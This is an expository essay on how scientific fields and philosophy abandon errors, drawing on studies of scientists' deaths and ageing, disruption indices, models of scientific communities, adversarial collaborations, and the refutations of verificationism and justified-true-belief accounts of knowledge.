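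Azoulay and colleagues doubt that star scientists' control of money or journals explains much about why outsiders stayed out of the stars' fields. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 stars sat on panels that judge federal grant applications, and only three others edited journals. The researchers think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Non-collaborators' output rose by 13 per cent after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with a statistically uncertain 4 per cent after the death of a less-cited star. When stars are ranked by funding, the increases are 18 and 1 per cent.

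This can happen even if outsiders aren't afraid of anybody. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?*, philosopher of science Kevin Zollman points out that scientists have more ideas than time and may avoid one that would take a lot of effort to get accepted. Such deterrence is hard to observe, and Azoulay and colleagues infer it largely by ruling out formal control. But their data on panels and editors do not cover ordinary refereeing, where a star who holds no office can still recommend rejecting a paper.

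Control by the people left behind may matter more. Among the more eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by 14 per cent after the death when few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, but showed no rise when more of them had. Growth also seemed weaker in subfields where people worked closely together or shared a narrow set of ideas. These are correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

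It is also unclear whether the newcomers corrected anything. Azoulay told Undark that "we don't really know" whether they were turning against the star, and he and his colleagues found no sign that the newcomers' papers were particularly disruptive. The newcomers did not publish more in total, but wrote more in the star's subfield and less in others, where their absence may have let errors survive. Patterns in the life sciences may not carry over to mathematics, where people often work alone, or to particle physics, where research depends on shared machines.

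### The nostalgia effect

Most scientists are not stars, and most leave a field for reasons other than death. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans studied ordinary careers in a May 2026 article in *Science*. Their sample, as described in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026), included 12.5 million scholars with at least three publications who published between 1960 and 2020. As their careers went on, scholars became more likely to combine earlier work from areas nobody had connected before, and less likely to produce disruptive work, which displaces what came before it.

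Their references also grew older, by an average of about one month for each year of a career. Cui and colleagues call this the nostalgia effect. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before the scientist's first publication. Wu, who studied network theory as a graduate student, now recommends twenty-year-old papers to students.

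A lag of a month a year is small. A scientist who stopped reading at the start of a career and kept citing the same papers would have references that aged by twelve months a year. The average scientist falls behind at about a twelfth of that rate, which adds up to a little more than three years over a forty-year career. A gap this small is hard to reconcile with Evans's claim that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them", as is the evidence on Darwin and continental drift.

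The rate differs by field. An earlier version of the research, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), put it at about seven weeks a year in mathematics and about two weeks in medicine. A mathematician who cites old papers is not necessarily out of date, because an old proof is as good as a new one.

Cui and colleagues also concluded that older researchers push younger ones towards older references, both as heads of laboratories and as reviewers. They compared preprints, the versions that authors post before peer review, with the published papers, and looked at citation patterns within research groups. This pressure could entrench an error, but it could also help to catch one. For example, a reviewer in 1860 who told an author to read Mayer's fifteen-year-old calculation would have corrected a mistake by adding an old reference.

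The same difficulty arises with criticism. In the earlier version, Cui and colleagues used a language-processing program to find contrasting citations, which dispute the cited work or set it against the author's own claim. Scientists made more of these citations later in their careers, disproportionately against papers by younger authors. Cui and colleagues interpret this as defence against new ideas. But the category includes simple comparisons as well as criticism, and the data don't show whether the critics were right. Experienced scientists may criticise new work more because they have seen similar mistakes before.

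Cui and colleagues found that topics turned over more slowly in fields with more scientists past their twentieth year of publishing. The ageing usually came before the slowdown, which suggests that young scientists were not simply avoiding stagnant fields, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not establish the cause. It is also hard to tell from comparing young and old scientists how individuals change with age, because weaker scientists may leave early. Clancy's *Age and the impact of innovations* discusses research by Huifeng Yu and colleagues on about seven million biomedical articles. Gerald Marschke, one of Yu's co-authors, told SciTechDaily that the older scientists still working "have stood the test of time" but are on average past their best.

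### How to measure disruption

The usual measure of disruption is the CD index, which depends only on citations. Take any paper and count the later papers that cite it without citing any of its references (*A*), those that cite both it and at least one of its references (*B*), and those that cite its references but not the paper itself (*C*). The index is

(*A* − *B*) ÷ (*A* + *B* + *C*).

With 60 papers in *A*, 20 in *B* and 20 in *C*, the score is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4. Scores range from −1, when everyone cites the paper together with the work it was built on, to +1, when everyone who cites the paper cites none of that work.

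The score can change for reasons unrelated to originality. Suppose authors start writing longer reference lists, so 20 of the 60 papers in *A* now also cite one of the older works. *A* and *B* are then both 40, and the score drops from 0.4 to zero. A paper with only one citation can also get a perfect score, if no other paper cites any of its references. Deng, Gu and colleagues note in *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science* that highly disruptive papers are not necessarily milestones and may have very few citations.

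The index also works badly for simultaneous discoveries. If two papers report the same discovery and one cites the other, later authors who fairly credit both will lower the citing paper's score. Physics World reports that a rival measure from researchers at Indiana and Binghamton universities identified landmark papers more consistently. The ten papers on which the two measures differed most all involved simultaneous discoveries.

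Scoring papers differently can reverse the apparent effect of age. Wang (2026), in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, describes a study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, of more than 11 million papers by about 206,000 researchers with careers of over forty years. The research team selected papers with high CD scores and checked whether later work had displaced them in turn. The chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell over a career, as Cui and colleagues had found. But the chance of writing one that stayed disruptive rose from about 1 per cent early on to about 2.2 per cent after forty years.

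That might mean that experienced scientists are better at picking ideas that last. It might also mean that famous people's papers keep attracting citations, an explanation the research team itself suggests. Sam Arts of KU Leuven told Wang that a paper's survival in a citation network is not the same as the lasting influence of its ideas. Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University added that a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior colleague to sign the paper, so readers can't tell from the list of authors whose idea it was. Since everyone in the sample had lasted forty years, the results are weak evidence about people who left earlier.

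These measures, like plain citation counts, cannot identify a correction, because researchers stop citing older work for many reasons besides errors in it. A false but exciting result could score as highly as a true one.

### Correcting and forgetting

Turnover makes a field more accurate only if newcomers are more likely to drop false beliefs than true ones. People who leave a field take both kinds with them. Suppose a fifth of a field's beliefs are false, and a new generation drops half of the field's beliefs at random. The field loses half its errors, but it also loses four true beliefs for every false one, and a fifth of the beliefs that remain are still false.

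A good way to tell correction from forgetting is to ask whether the belief would have disappeared just as surely if it had been true. If students learn the case for the old view and reject it on the evidence, they would have been less likely to reject it had it been true, so turnover has corrected an error. If they never hear of the old view, it would have disappeared either way, and the field has only forgotten it.

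The growth that Azoulay and colleagues observed after a star scientist's death looks more like a change of subject than a refutation. Articles by outsiders that cited none of the star's work increased by 16 per cent, while those that cited at least some of it increased by 8 per cent.

It can be dangerous for a new generation to forget a true belief, as the history of scurvy shows. The British navy began issuing lemon juice to its sailors in 1795, and the disease largely disappeared from the fleet. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contains far less vitamin C. Few people noticed, because steamships had made voyages shorter. When scurvy broke out on later polar expeditions, nobody was left who had seen the fleet before lemon juice, and many doctors blamed tainted meat.

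Newcomers have advantages as critics. They have no reputation to protect, and they can be the outsiders Longino wanted. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, analysed more than 28 million articles and found that teams with many first-time authors tend to produce more disruptive work. But beginners learn from the people they will replace. If everyone teaches the same error, a new generation can inherit it, and successive AI models that learn from largely the same texts may reproduce it even more faithfully. Surveys have also found differences between generations of philosophers, but such differences alone don't show which generation is right.

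Established scientists can also be useful as gatekeepers. Azoulay and Graff Zivin suggest that keeping outsiders out may help a young field, because its members can build on shared assumptions and methods without constantly defending them. But established scientists may continue to exclude outsiders after those assumptions have started to fail.

How much a field loses when its members leave depends partly on what they have written down. Geologists rejected Wegener's evidence for continental drift, but the records were still available to people who had learned to dismiss them. Gould recounts in *The Validation of Continental Drift* that once plate tectonics gave geologists a reason to expect drift, they "exhumed" the old data from continental rocks and presented them as conclusive proof.

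## When does argument between opponents expose an error?

The geologists who accepted continental drift in the 1960s had mostly changed their minds, so a field does not always have to wait for its members to retire to correct an error. Sometimes a good objection from an opponent is enough. But physiologists ignored Mayer's good objection to Liebig's theory of muscle for two decades, so whether an argument corrects an error depends on more than the quality of the objection.

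### Reasoning alone and reasoning against someone

In laboratory experiments, people fail simple logic problems and show confirmation bias, seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that we should expect this if reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Speakers need reasons to persuade listeners who will not take a surprising claim on trust, and listeners need to tell good reasons from bad ones to avoid being misled. On this view, it is efficient for speakers to look for the best arguments for their own position and leave their opponents to find the flaws.

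If so, people should be poor critics of their own views and much better critics of other people's. When researchers asked people to think alone about a question such as what causes school failure, and then to defend their answer, most failed to anticipate counterarguments. But when an experimenter presented mock jurors with a verdict different from the one they had reached, nearly all could argue against it.

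The most dramatic evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle about four cards that each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might be E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is pointless, since the rule allows any letter there. Many people choose the 4 anyway and overlook the 7. They look for a card that fits the rule and miss one that could refute it, which is much the same mistake as never testing a popular theory.

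Only about 10 per cent of people solve the task alone. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70 to 80 per cent of groups of five or six students solved it. Other experiments found smaller gains, with success rates rising from 9 to 50 per cent in a 2007 experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu and from 20 to 63 per cent in a 2016 experiment by Mercier and colleagues.

Part of the gain comes from members who already know the answer and convince the others. If one person in ten can solve the task alone, a group of five has a 41 per cent chance of including a solver (1 − 0.9⁵), and a group of six has a 47 per cent chance. That would account for more than half of Moshman and Geil's result. Some of the remaining groups may have assembled the answer from members who were each partly right, which Mercier and Sperber report is a common finding in research on groups. But the experiment had only twenty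 groups, so chance may also have contributed.

Mercier and Sperber argue that the others did not simply copy the cleverest group member, because the transcripts show that most people gave up their first answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong. General intelligence also correlates only weakly (0.33) with solving the task. Greater effort alone does not seem to explain the groups' success either, since paying people for correct answers generally does not help.

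An experiment without discussion is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced group discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions. The bidders had conflicting interests, yet they learned as much as people in cooperating groups. The researchers attributed this to the pooling of information and to the payoffs, which gave bidders feedback on their choices. Perhaps people most need exposure to other judgments and a clear signal when they are wrong, which argument provides and a market can also provide.

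Other critics accept that reasoning may have begun as a tool for arguing, but think people have since used it for private reflection and planning. How reasoning evolved matters less here than whether the results apply outside the laboratory. The Wason task has a correct answer that anyone can check once somebody explains the 7 card, but Mercier and Sperber themselves describe the results across all kinds of group tasks as very mixed. The dispute over muscle eventually became rather like the Wason task because both sides accepted the same kind of measurement as a test, but many scholarly disputes have no test that both sides accept.

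### Why a field may need people who look wrong

An argument needs somebody on each side, but if everyone is reasonable and has the same evidence, they will tend to choose the same theory.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this with a fable about eighteenth-century chemistry. Chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston until Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry replaced that explanation. In the fable, the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist followed the evidence, the whole profession would switch sides as soon as the news arrived. Each chemist would have behaved rationally, but they would all be working on a theory barely more probable than its rival.

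Kitcher makes the point more precise with a model of chemists who can use either of two methods to find the structure of an important molecule. If *n* people work on a method, its chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the limit the chance approaches as more people join and *k* determines how quickly it gets there. Each additional person adds less than the one before. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods will work.

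Take fifty chemists, with *p* = 0.6 for the better method, *p* = 0.3 for the worse one and *k* = 0.1 for both:

| Chemists on the better method | Chemists on the worse method | Chance that somebody finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 60% |
| 36 | 14 | 81% |
| 28 | 22 | 83% |

The last row shows the best possible division. Nobody choosing a method on its merits alone would join the twenty-two chemists using the worse one, but ambition can bring a field close to the same result. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. When all fifty chemists use the better method, each has a 1.2 per cent chance of the prize. The first to switch to the worse method, working alone, has a 2.9 per cent chance. Chemists keep switching until 36 use the better method and 14 use the worse one, at which point nobody gains by switching.

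This arrangement can break down when a method has no chance of success unless enough people work on it. One scientist who switches to it alone gains nothing, so a large field can get stuck. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving a whole team at once. Eminent scientists can evidently help a neglected idea as well as deter outsiders from pursuing one.

Kitcher argues that working on the weaker theory without believing it makes little sense for scientists who want only to hold true beliefs themselves, because a theory that is probably false is likely to lead them to more falsehoods. It makes sense for people who care whether the community gets the right answer, who want a prize, or who are just stubborn. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing Wegener's ideas in the 1920s and 1930s, when apparently rigorous calculations showed that no force could move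 continents. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable. Joseph Priestley was similarly stubborn about phlogiston and turned out to be wrong, but chemists at least learned that the theory had received every chance.

### When bad luck travels fast

Unlike the chemists in Kitcher's model, real scientists have to find out how good each method is, and they learn this partly from one another's results. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how this learning can go wrong even when everyone is honest and draws the correct conclusions from the data.

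Imagine an old treatment that cures 50 per cent of patients and a new one that cures either 60 or 40 per cent. The new treatment is in fact the better one, but the four researchers don't know this. Their initial probabilities that it is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that seems more promising, so only C and D try the new one, on one patient each. Both patients fail to recover. A failure is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so each failure that a researcher hears about multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by two-thirds:

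| Researcher | Belief at the start | After hearing of both failures | Knowing only their own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the researchers share their results, all four end up below 0.5 and return to the old treatment. They will never discover their mistake, because further work on the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one. The chance of this is 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If they don't share their results, D carries on with the new treatment. D's next patient has a 60 per cent chance of recovering, which would bring D's belief back to 0.66.

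Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In one arrangement, all the researchers saw each other's results, while in another they formed a circle and each saw only their two neighbours' results. The circle settled on the better treatment more often, but took much longer. In the circle, a run of bad luck could discourage a few neighbours without stopping work everywhere else.

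Something similar happened in research on stomach ulcers. Scientists had suspected since 1875 that bacteria cause them. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. He had used a standard stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. The study was large and careful, nearly everybody believed it, and most researchers turned to stomach acid instead. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall did not publish their evidence for the bacterium until 1984, and at first they too were disbelieved. They received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

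The bacterial theory still had some defenders. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. The authorities eventually fined him, and he could not get his results published, so his evidence was of little use to the field.

### How often does less sharing help?

Zollman's model is weak grounds for concluding that scientists should generally share less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) reran it with a wider range of settings and found that sparse networks had a noticeable advantage only when the treatments were nearly equal, the samples small and the researchers few. Zollman had described the advantage as holding whatever the difference between the treatments.

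In their first comparison, ten researchers each treated 1,000 patients per round, and the old treatment cured 50 per cent. When the new treatment cured 51 per cent, the circle succeeded more often than the fully connected group, but by less than two percentage points. At 52.5 per cent or higher, there was no difference, because large trials seldom mislead unless the treatments are almost equally effective. If the new treatment's true cure rate is 50.1 per cent, a trial of 1,000 patients has about a 46 per cent chance of producing more failures than successes. That chance falls to about 25 per cent at a cure rate of 51 per cent, and to about 5 per cent at 52.5 per cent.

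Sharing less can also make a group much slower. With 100 researchers and a cure rate of 50.1 per cent, the circle found the better treatment in 100 per cent of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12 per cent, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which settings match a real field. Some fields may well resemble the difficult cases. The typical effect in the SCORE replications of social and behavioural research was small, and many original studies in psychology had fewer than a hundred participants. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that even in difficult cases, hiding good data is a strange way to deal with having too little of it. Researchers could instead demand more evidence before dropping a theory, or some could keep testing the less popular option while everyone shares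 their results.

All these models support the view that a field needs transient diversity, in which people pursue different ideas for long enough to test them, but not forever. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists among the many ways to get it habits that are slow to change, noisy communication and sparse networks. Too much diversity is harmful. When researchers in such models are both very stubborn and poorly informed about one another's results, they may still disagree after thousands of rounds.

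### Agreeing in advance what would count as losing

The researchers in Zollman's model all interpret a failure in the same way. Real opponents often disagree about what a failure means, and they may decide how to interpret a result only after seeing it. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to prevent this by designing a study together and agreeing beforehand which results would count against each side.

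The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was the best-known advocate of adversarial collaboration, in which scientists who disagree run a study together. In 2001 Kahneman, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published a protocol for it. A scientist should propose a joint experiment instead of writing a hostile critique, if necessary with a trusted colleague as arbiter. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and states in advance how it would interpret unwelcome ones. The arbiter controls the data and records these statements, because people misremember what they predicted. Both sides accept that the first experiment will probably be inconclusive, and each may propose another. Everyone signs the final article, but if one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other. Kahneman and Hertwig had tried this themselves, with Mellers as arbiter, in a dispute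 about errors in judging probabilities. After three experiments, they still interpreted the findings differently.

A later collaboration did settle a dispute. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had collected more than a million reports from people's phones during their daily lives, found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Mellers as arbiter and published a joint paper in 2023. They found that happiness levelled off with income only among roughly the least happy fifth of the sample and kept rising for everyone else.

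Both sides had made a mistake. Kahneman and Deaton had used questions that reasonably happy people could easily answer positively, so the answers distinguished degrees of unhappiness much better than degrees of happiness. Killingsworth had looked at averages, which hid the unhappy minority. The dispute was easier to resolve because the data already existed and each side turned out to be partly right, so neither had to give up its whole theory.

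### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium attempted a much more difficult test, of two leading theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. As Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* explains, global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, associates consciousness with the broadcast of information throughout large parts of the brain. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory associates it with the way a network's parts form a unified whole, and predicts that it occurs mainly towards the back of the cortex.

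*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, with Dehaene and Tononi both as co-authors. Researchers committed to neither theory ran the study. They showed 256 people clearly visible images for varying lengths of time and recorded brain activity with scanners that track blood flow, sensors that pick up magnetic fields, and electrodes inside the skull. The duration mattered because the theories disagree about what happens while an image stays in view. Tononi's theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain will stay active and synchronised throughout. Dehaene's predicts that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, will show a burst of activity, or "ignition", when the image appears and another when it disappears.

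Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results in *Nature*:

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the image | Found |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised | Not found |
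| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees | Found for some features of the images but not others |
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex ignites again when the image disappears | Generally not found |

Supporters of integrated information theory conceded that the synchronisation was missing, but concluded that the results corroborated their overall claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. Supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. They could argue, for instance, that people's attention had already moved on when an unimportant image disappeared. They cannot easily blame the instruments, though. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an October 2026 article on how to measure consciousness, reports that the instruments recorded strong responses in other brain areas when the images disappeared,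 and in the same prefrontal sites when the images appeared.

The consortium declined to name a winner. It followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that a failed prediction counts against a research programme if its defenders have to keep patching it, but does not refute it outright. This is a reasonable way to treat a theory with many parts, but it lets each side decide that the failed part was not essential.

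Relations outside the collaboration were worse. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point in September 2023, after the initial results, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The article also mentions a 2024 count of more than 200 theories of consciousness. With so many alternatives, evidence against one of two competing theories does little to show that the other is right, and an assumption that both share may go untested, as Longino warned.

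Still, the two camps have kept working together. McGill University's *Landmark collaboration probes the foundations of consciousness* mentions a second large study under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for further tests in mice and non-human primates, and its authors again include supporters of both theories. Kahneman's protocol allowed for such slow progress by treating the first experiment as a beginning.

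### When debate hardens positions

Discussion among people who already agree tends to make them more extreme. Each person offers reasons for the shared view, nobody challenges them, and everyone leaves with more reasons than before. Mercier and Sperber note that this happens in juries and committees that have to deliberate whether or not anyone disagrees. It could also happen when copies of a single AI model debate one another. When people start out divided, discussion often brings them closer together. For argument to expose an error, the disagreement has to be real, or somebody has to work hard at attacking the common view.

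Opponents who really disagree also need an agreed way to tell who is wrong. In the card puzzle, someone can turn over the 7, and in the dispute about happiness, both sides accepted the same data. Without a shared test, people use their skill at finding arguments to protect their own side. When classic findings failed to replicate, their defenders mostly appealed to differences in method. Such objections are sometimes correct, so a good way to judge one is to ask whether the people raising it would have done so if the result had gone their way. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents settle that question by recording their objections before they know the result.

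Sharing evidence matters most when some participants will not change their minds whatever the data show. Rosenstock and colleagues point to a model by Holman and Bruner in which biased researchers only try to persuade the others. In that model, well-connected communities, where researchers see more of one another's results, did better than sparse ones, the reverse of Zollman's result. How people argue also matters. Moshman, reviewing research on reasoning in small groups, finds that groups can be less rational than their members, and stresses respect both for reasons and for the people who give them.

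Opponents may be the last to change their minds, but their argument can still persuade the people watching. Flint still disagreed with Pavy after the British army had changed its rations. Dehaene and Tononi may never give up their theories, but a student choosing between them can now look up which predictions failed and check that both men had agreed to the test.

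## How does philosophy abandon a mistaken position?

Dehaene and Tononi could agree on an experiment that might count against either of their theories, but philosophers seldom can. No measurement will show whether free will is compatible with the laws of physics, and the two sides of such a dispute usually accept the same facts. Yet philosophers do give up positions, sometimes soon after a very short publication. Their most effective tool is the counterexample, a real or invented case that shows a general claim to be false.

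### A definition that let everything in

The logical positivists, a movement that began in Vienna in the 1920s, thought much of traditional philosophy was meaningless rather than false. Their test was the verifiability principle, which holds roughly that a statement about the world has meaning only if some possible observation bears on its truth. Friedrich Waismann first stated it explicitly in 1930, according to the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*. A. J. Ayer brought it to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He thought it meaningful to say there are mountains on the far side of the moon, because we know what observation would settle it, even though no rocket could yet take anyone there. But some metaphysicians wrote about "the Absolute", an all-embracing reality beyond experience, and no observation could settle whether it evolves.

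The verification principle proved very hard to state exactly. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame course notes, works through the attempts. If a statement is meaningful only when observations could prove it, "arsenic is poisonous" is meaningless, because no finite number of poisonings proves a general law. If it is meaningful only when observations could disprove it, "there is at least one red swan" is meaningless. Accepting statements that pass either test still excludes claims about electrons, which observations support but do not strictly imply. The positivists regarded science as the model of meaningful language, so they could not accept any of these results.

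Ayer's 1936 definition was looser. Under it, a statement is meaningful if, combined with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply by themselves. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that any sentence meets this test, because the other premises could be anything. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" together imply "this is red", which the second premise does not imply alone.

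In the second edition (1946), Ayer therefore restricted which premises could be used. A statement is directly verifiable if it reports an observation, or if it combines with observation statements to imply another observation statement that they don't imply on their own. It is indirectly verifiable if it implies a new observation with the help of other premises, each of which must be true by definition or already verifiable.

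The logician Alonzo Church refuted this version three years later in a review of barely two pages, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949). Church needed only three observation statements, none of which implies another. Let O1 be "the kettle is hot", O2 "the lamp is on" and O3 "the door is open", and let S be any sentence at all, such as "the Absolute is lazy". Now combine them:

(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

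In words, either the kettle is not hot and the lamp is on, or the door is open and the Absolute is not lazy.

1. Add O1. If the kettle is hot, the first half of the formula is false, so the second half must be true, and the door is open. O1 alone does not imply that. The formula is therefore directly verifiable, and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise.
2. Add S instead. If the Absolute is lazy, the second half is false, so the first half must be true, and the lamp is on. S has now helped to imply an observation, which makes it indirectly verifiable, unless the formula already implies O2 without S.
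3. Suppose it does. An either-or statement follows from each of its halves, so anything the formula implies must also follow from its second half. "The door is open and the Absolute is not lazy" would then imply that the lamp is on. The open door alone does not imply that, so not-S must contribute something, and not-S is directly verifiable.

Therefore, for any sentence S, either S or its negation passes the test. It would be absurd to call "the Absolute is not lazy" meaningful and "the Absolute is lazy" nonsense, so the definition excludes no sentence.

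Carl Hempel objected differently, using sentences such as "this is red and the Absolute is lazy". He assumed that every meaningful sentence is true or false, which a determined positivist could deny. Church assumed almost nothing beyond elementary logic and Ayer's own definition, so anyone resisting his argument had to change the definition.

The repaired definition lasted three years, and the whole episode took thirteen. In a 1978 television interview, Ayer remarked that nearly all of logical positivism had been false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* describes his lifelong view that nobody can learn substantive truths about the world by thought alone, and that philosophy should analyse the meaning of important terms. Church's proof does not bear on either claim. It also does not rule out a better definition, and philosophers went on proposing new ones for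 decades.

### Three pages about knowledge

Ayer was also among the targets of the best-known counterexamples in modern philosophy. In 1956 he proposed that people know something when it is true, they are sure of it, and they have the right to be sure. Roderick Chisholm published a similar definition a year later. Both are versions of the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

Gettier (1963) argued in the three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that someone who is justified in believing one thing is also justified in believing whatever they correctly deduce from it.

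In the first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. The conclusion is true, and Smith believes it for good reasons, but it seems wrong to say that he knows it.

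In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. This follows by the same rule about either-or statements that Church used. Smith has no idea where Brown is and picked the city at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown really is in Barcelona, so Smith is again right by luck.

Unlike Church's proof, these cases work only if readers agree that Smith lacks knowledge, and some may not. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that people from East Asia were less likely to agree than people from Western countries. That would have been a serious problem for the argument, but replication showed that the objection was mistaken. Later studies could not reproduce the result, according to Wikipedia's *Edmund Gettier*.

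Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, accepted the counterexamples quickly. Yet fifteen years earlier, in 1948, Bertrand Russell had described a similar case, in which a man looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time. Like Mayer's calculation about muscle, Russell's case attracted little attention as an objection to the accepted view. How widely philosophers had accepted the definition is also debatable. Wikipedia's *Gettier problem* quotes Alvin Plantinga's observation that it is hard to find many explicit statements of the definition from before 1963.

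Gettier had shown at most that the three conditions are not sufficient, so knowledge might still require all of them plus something else. One early proposal was that the reasoning must not rely on a false belief, as Smith's does. But a driver who looks at the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts relies on no false belief, and still seems to be right by luck. Robert Nozick suggested that people know something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. PhilPapers' *The Gettier Problem* describes a literature full of such repairs and of arguments that they fail. Other philosophers concluded that nobody can break knowledge down into simpler parts.

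The refutation is less complete than its reputation suggests. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 24 per cent of about a thousand respondents still accepted or leaned towards the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Another 32 per cent preferred some other analysis, and 31 per cent thought knowledge had no analysis. Some of the 24 per cent may use "justified" in a stricter sense than Gettier did, so that a lucky guess like Smith's doesn't count. Specialists may also be more likely to know of the refutation. Among respondents who chose one of the three listed answers, 20 per cent of epistemologists picked justified true belief, compared with 30 per cent of other philosophers.

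### Metaphysics comes back

The positivists' standard makes it meaningless to ask whether numbers exist, or whether a statue is a different thing from the clay it is made of. Philosophers now argue about both questions. Metaphysics was the second most common specialism among respondents to the 2020 survey, after epistemology.

Metaphysics came back partly through new arguments. W. V. Quine argued in 1948 that anyone who accepts a scientific theory is committed to the existence of whatever must exist for the theory to be true, which may include numbers. In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that water could not have been anything other than H₂O, even though chemists had to discover this by observation. His argument contradicted the positivists' view that all necessary truths are true by definition.

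The positivists would have rejected true metaphysical claims as readily as false ones, because they dismissed them all as meaningless. Their rejection of metaphysics was therefore not a correction, just as it is not a correction when a new generation forgets an old view. A positivist could answer that a meaningless sentence cannot be true, but this requires a workable test of meaning, which Ayer never found. In this respect, philosophy corrected an error when it returned to metaphysics.

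The failure of Ayer's definition undermined only the argument against metaphysics. It doesn't show that any metaphysician's answer is right, or that anyone will ever settle these disputes. Many philosophers still share something of the positivists' suspicion. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent thought that questions about what exists have substantive answers that do not depend on how we choose to speak. Another 28 per cent preferred a more modest form of realism, and 12 per cent rejected realism about such questions. Among those who chose one of these three views, 69 per cent of metaphysicians took the strongest, compared with 40 per cent of other philosophers. This may be because metaphysicians understand the questions better, but people who think the questions are empty are also unlikely to specialise in them.

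Some of the rejected ideas did not return. The Absolute belonged to a form of idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, and only 7 per cent of respondents in 2020 favoured idealism about the external world. Russell and G. E. Moore had attacked the British idealists long before Ayer's book, so the case against idealism never depended on the verifiability principle.

### Changed minds and changed members

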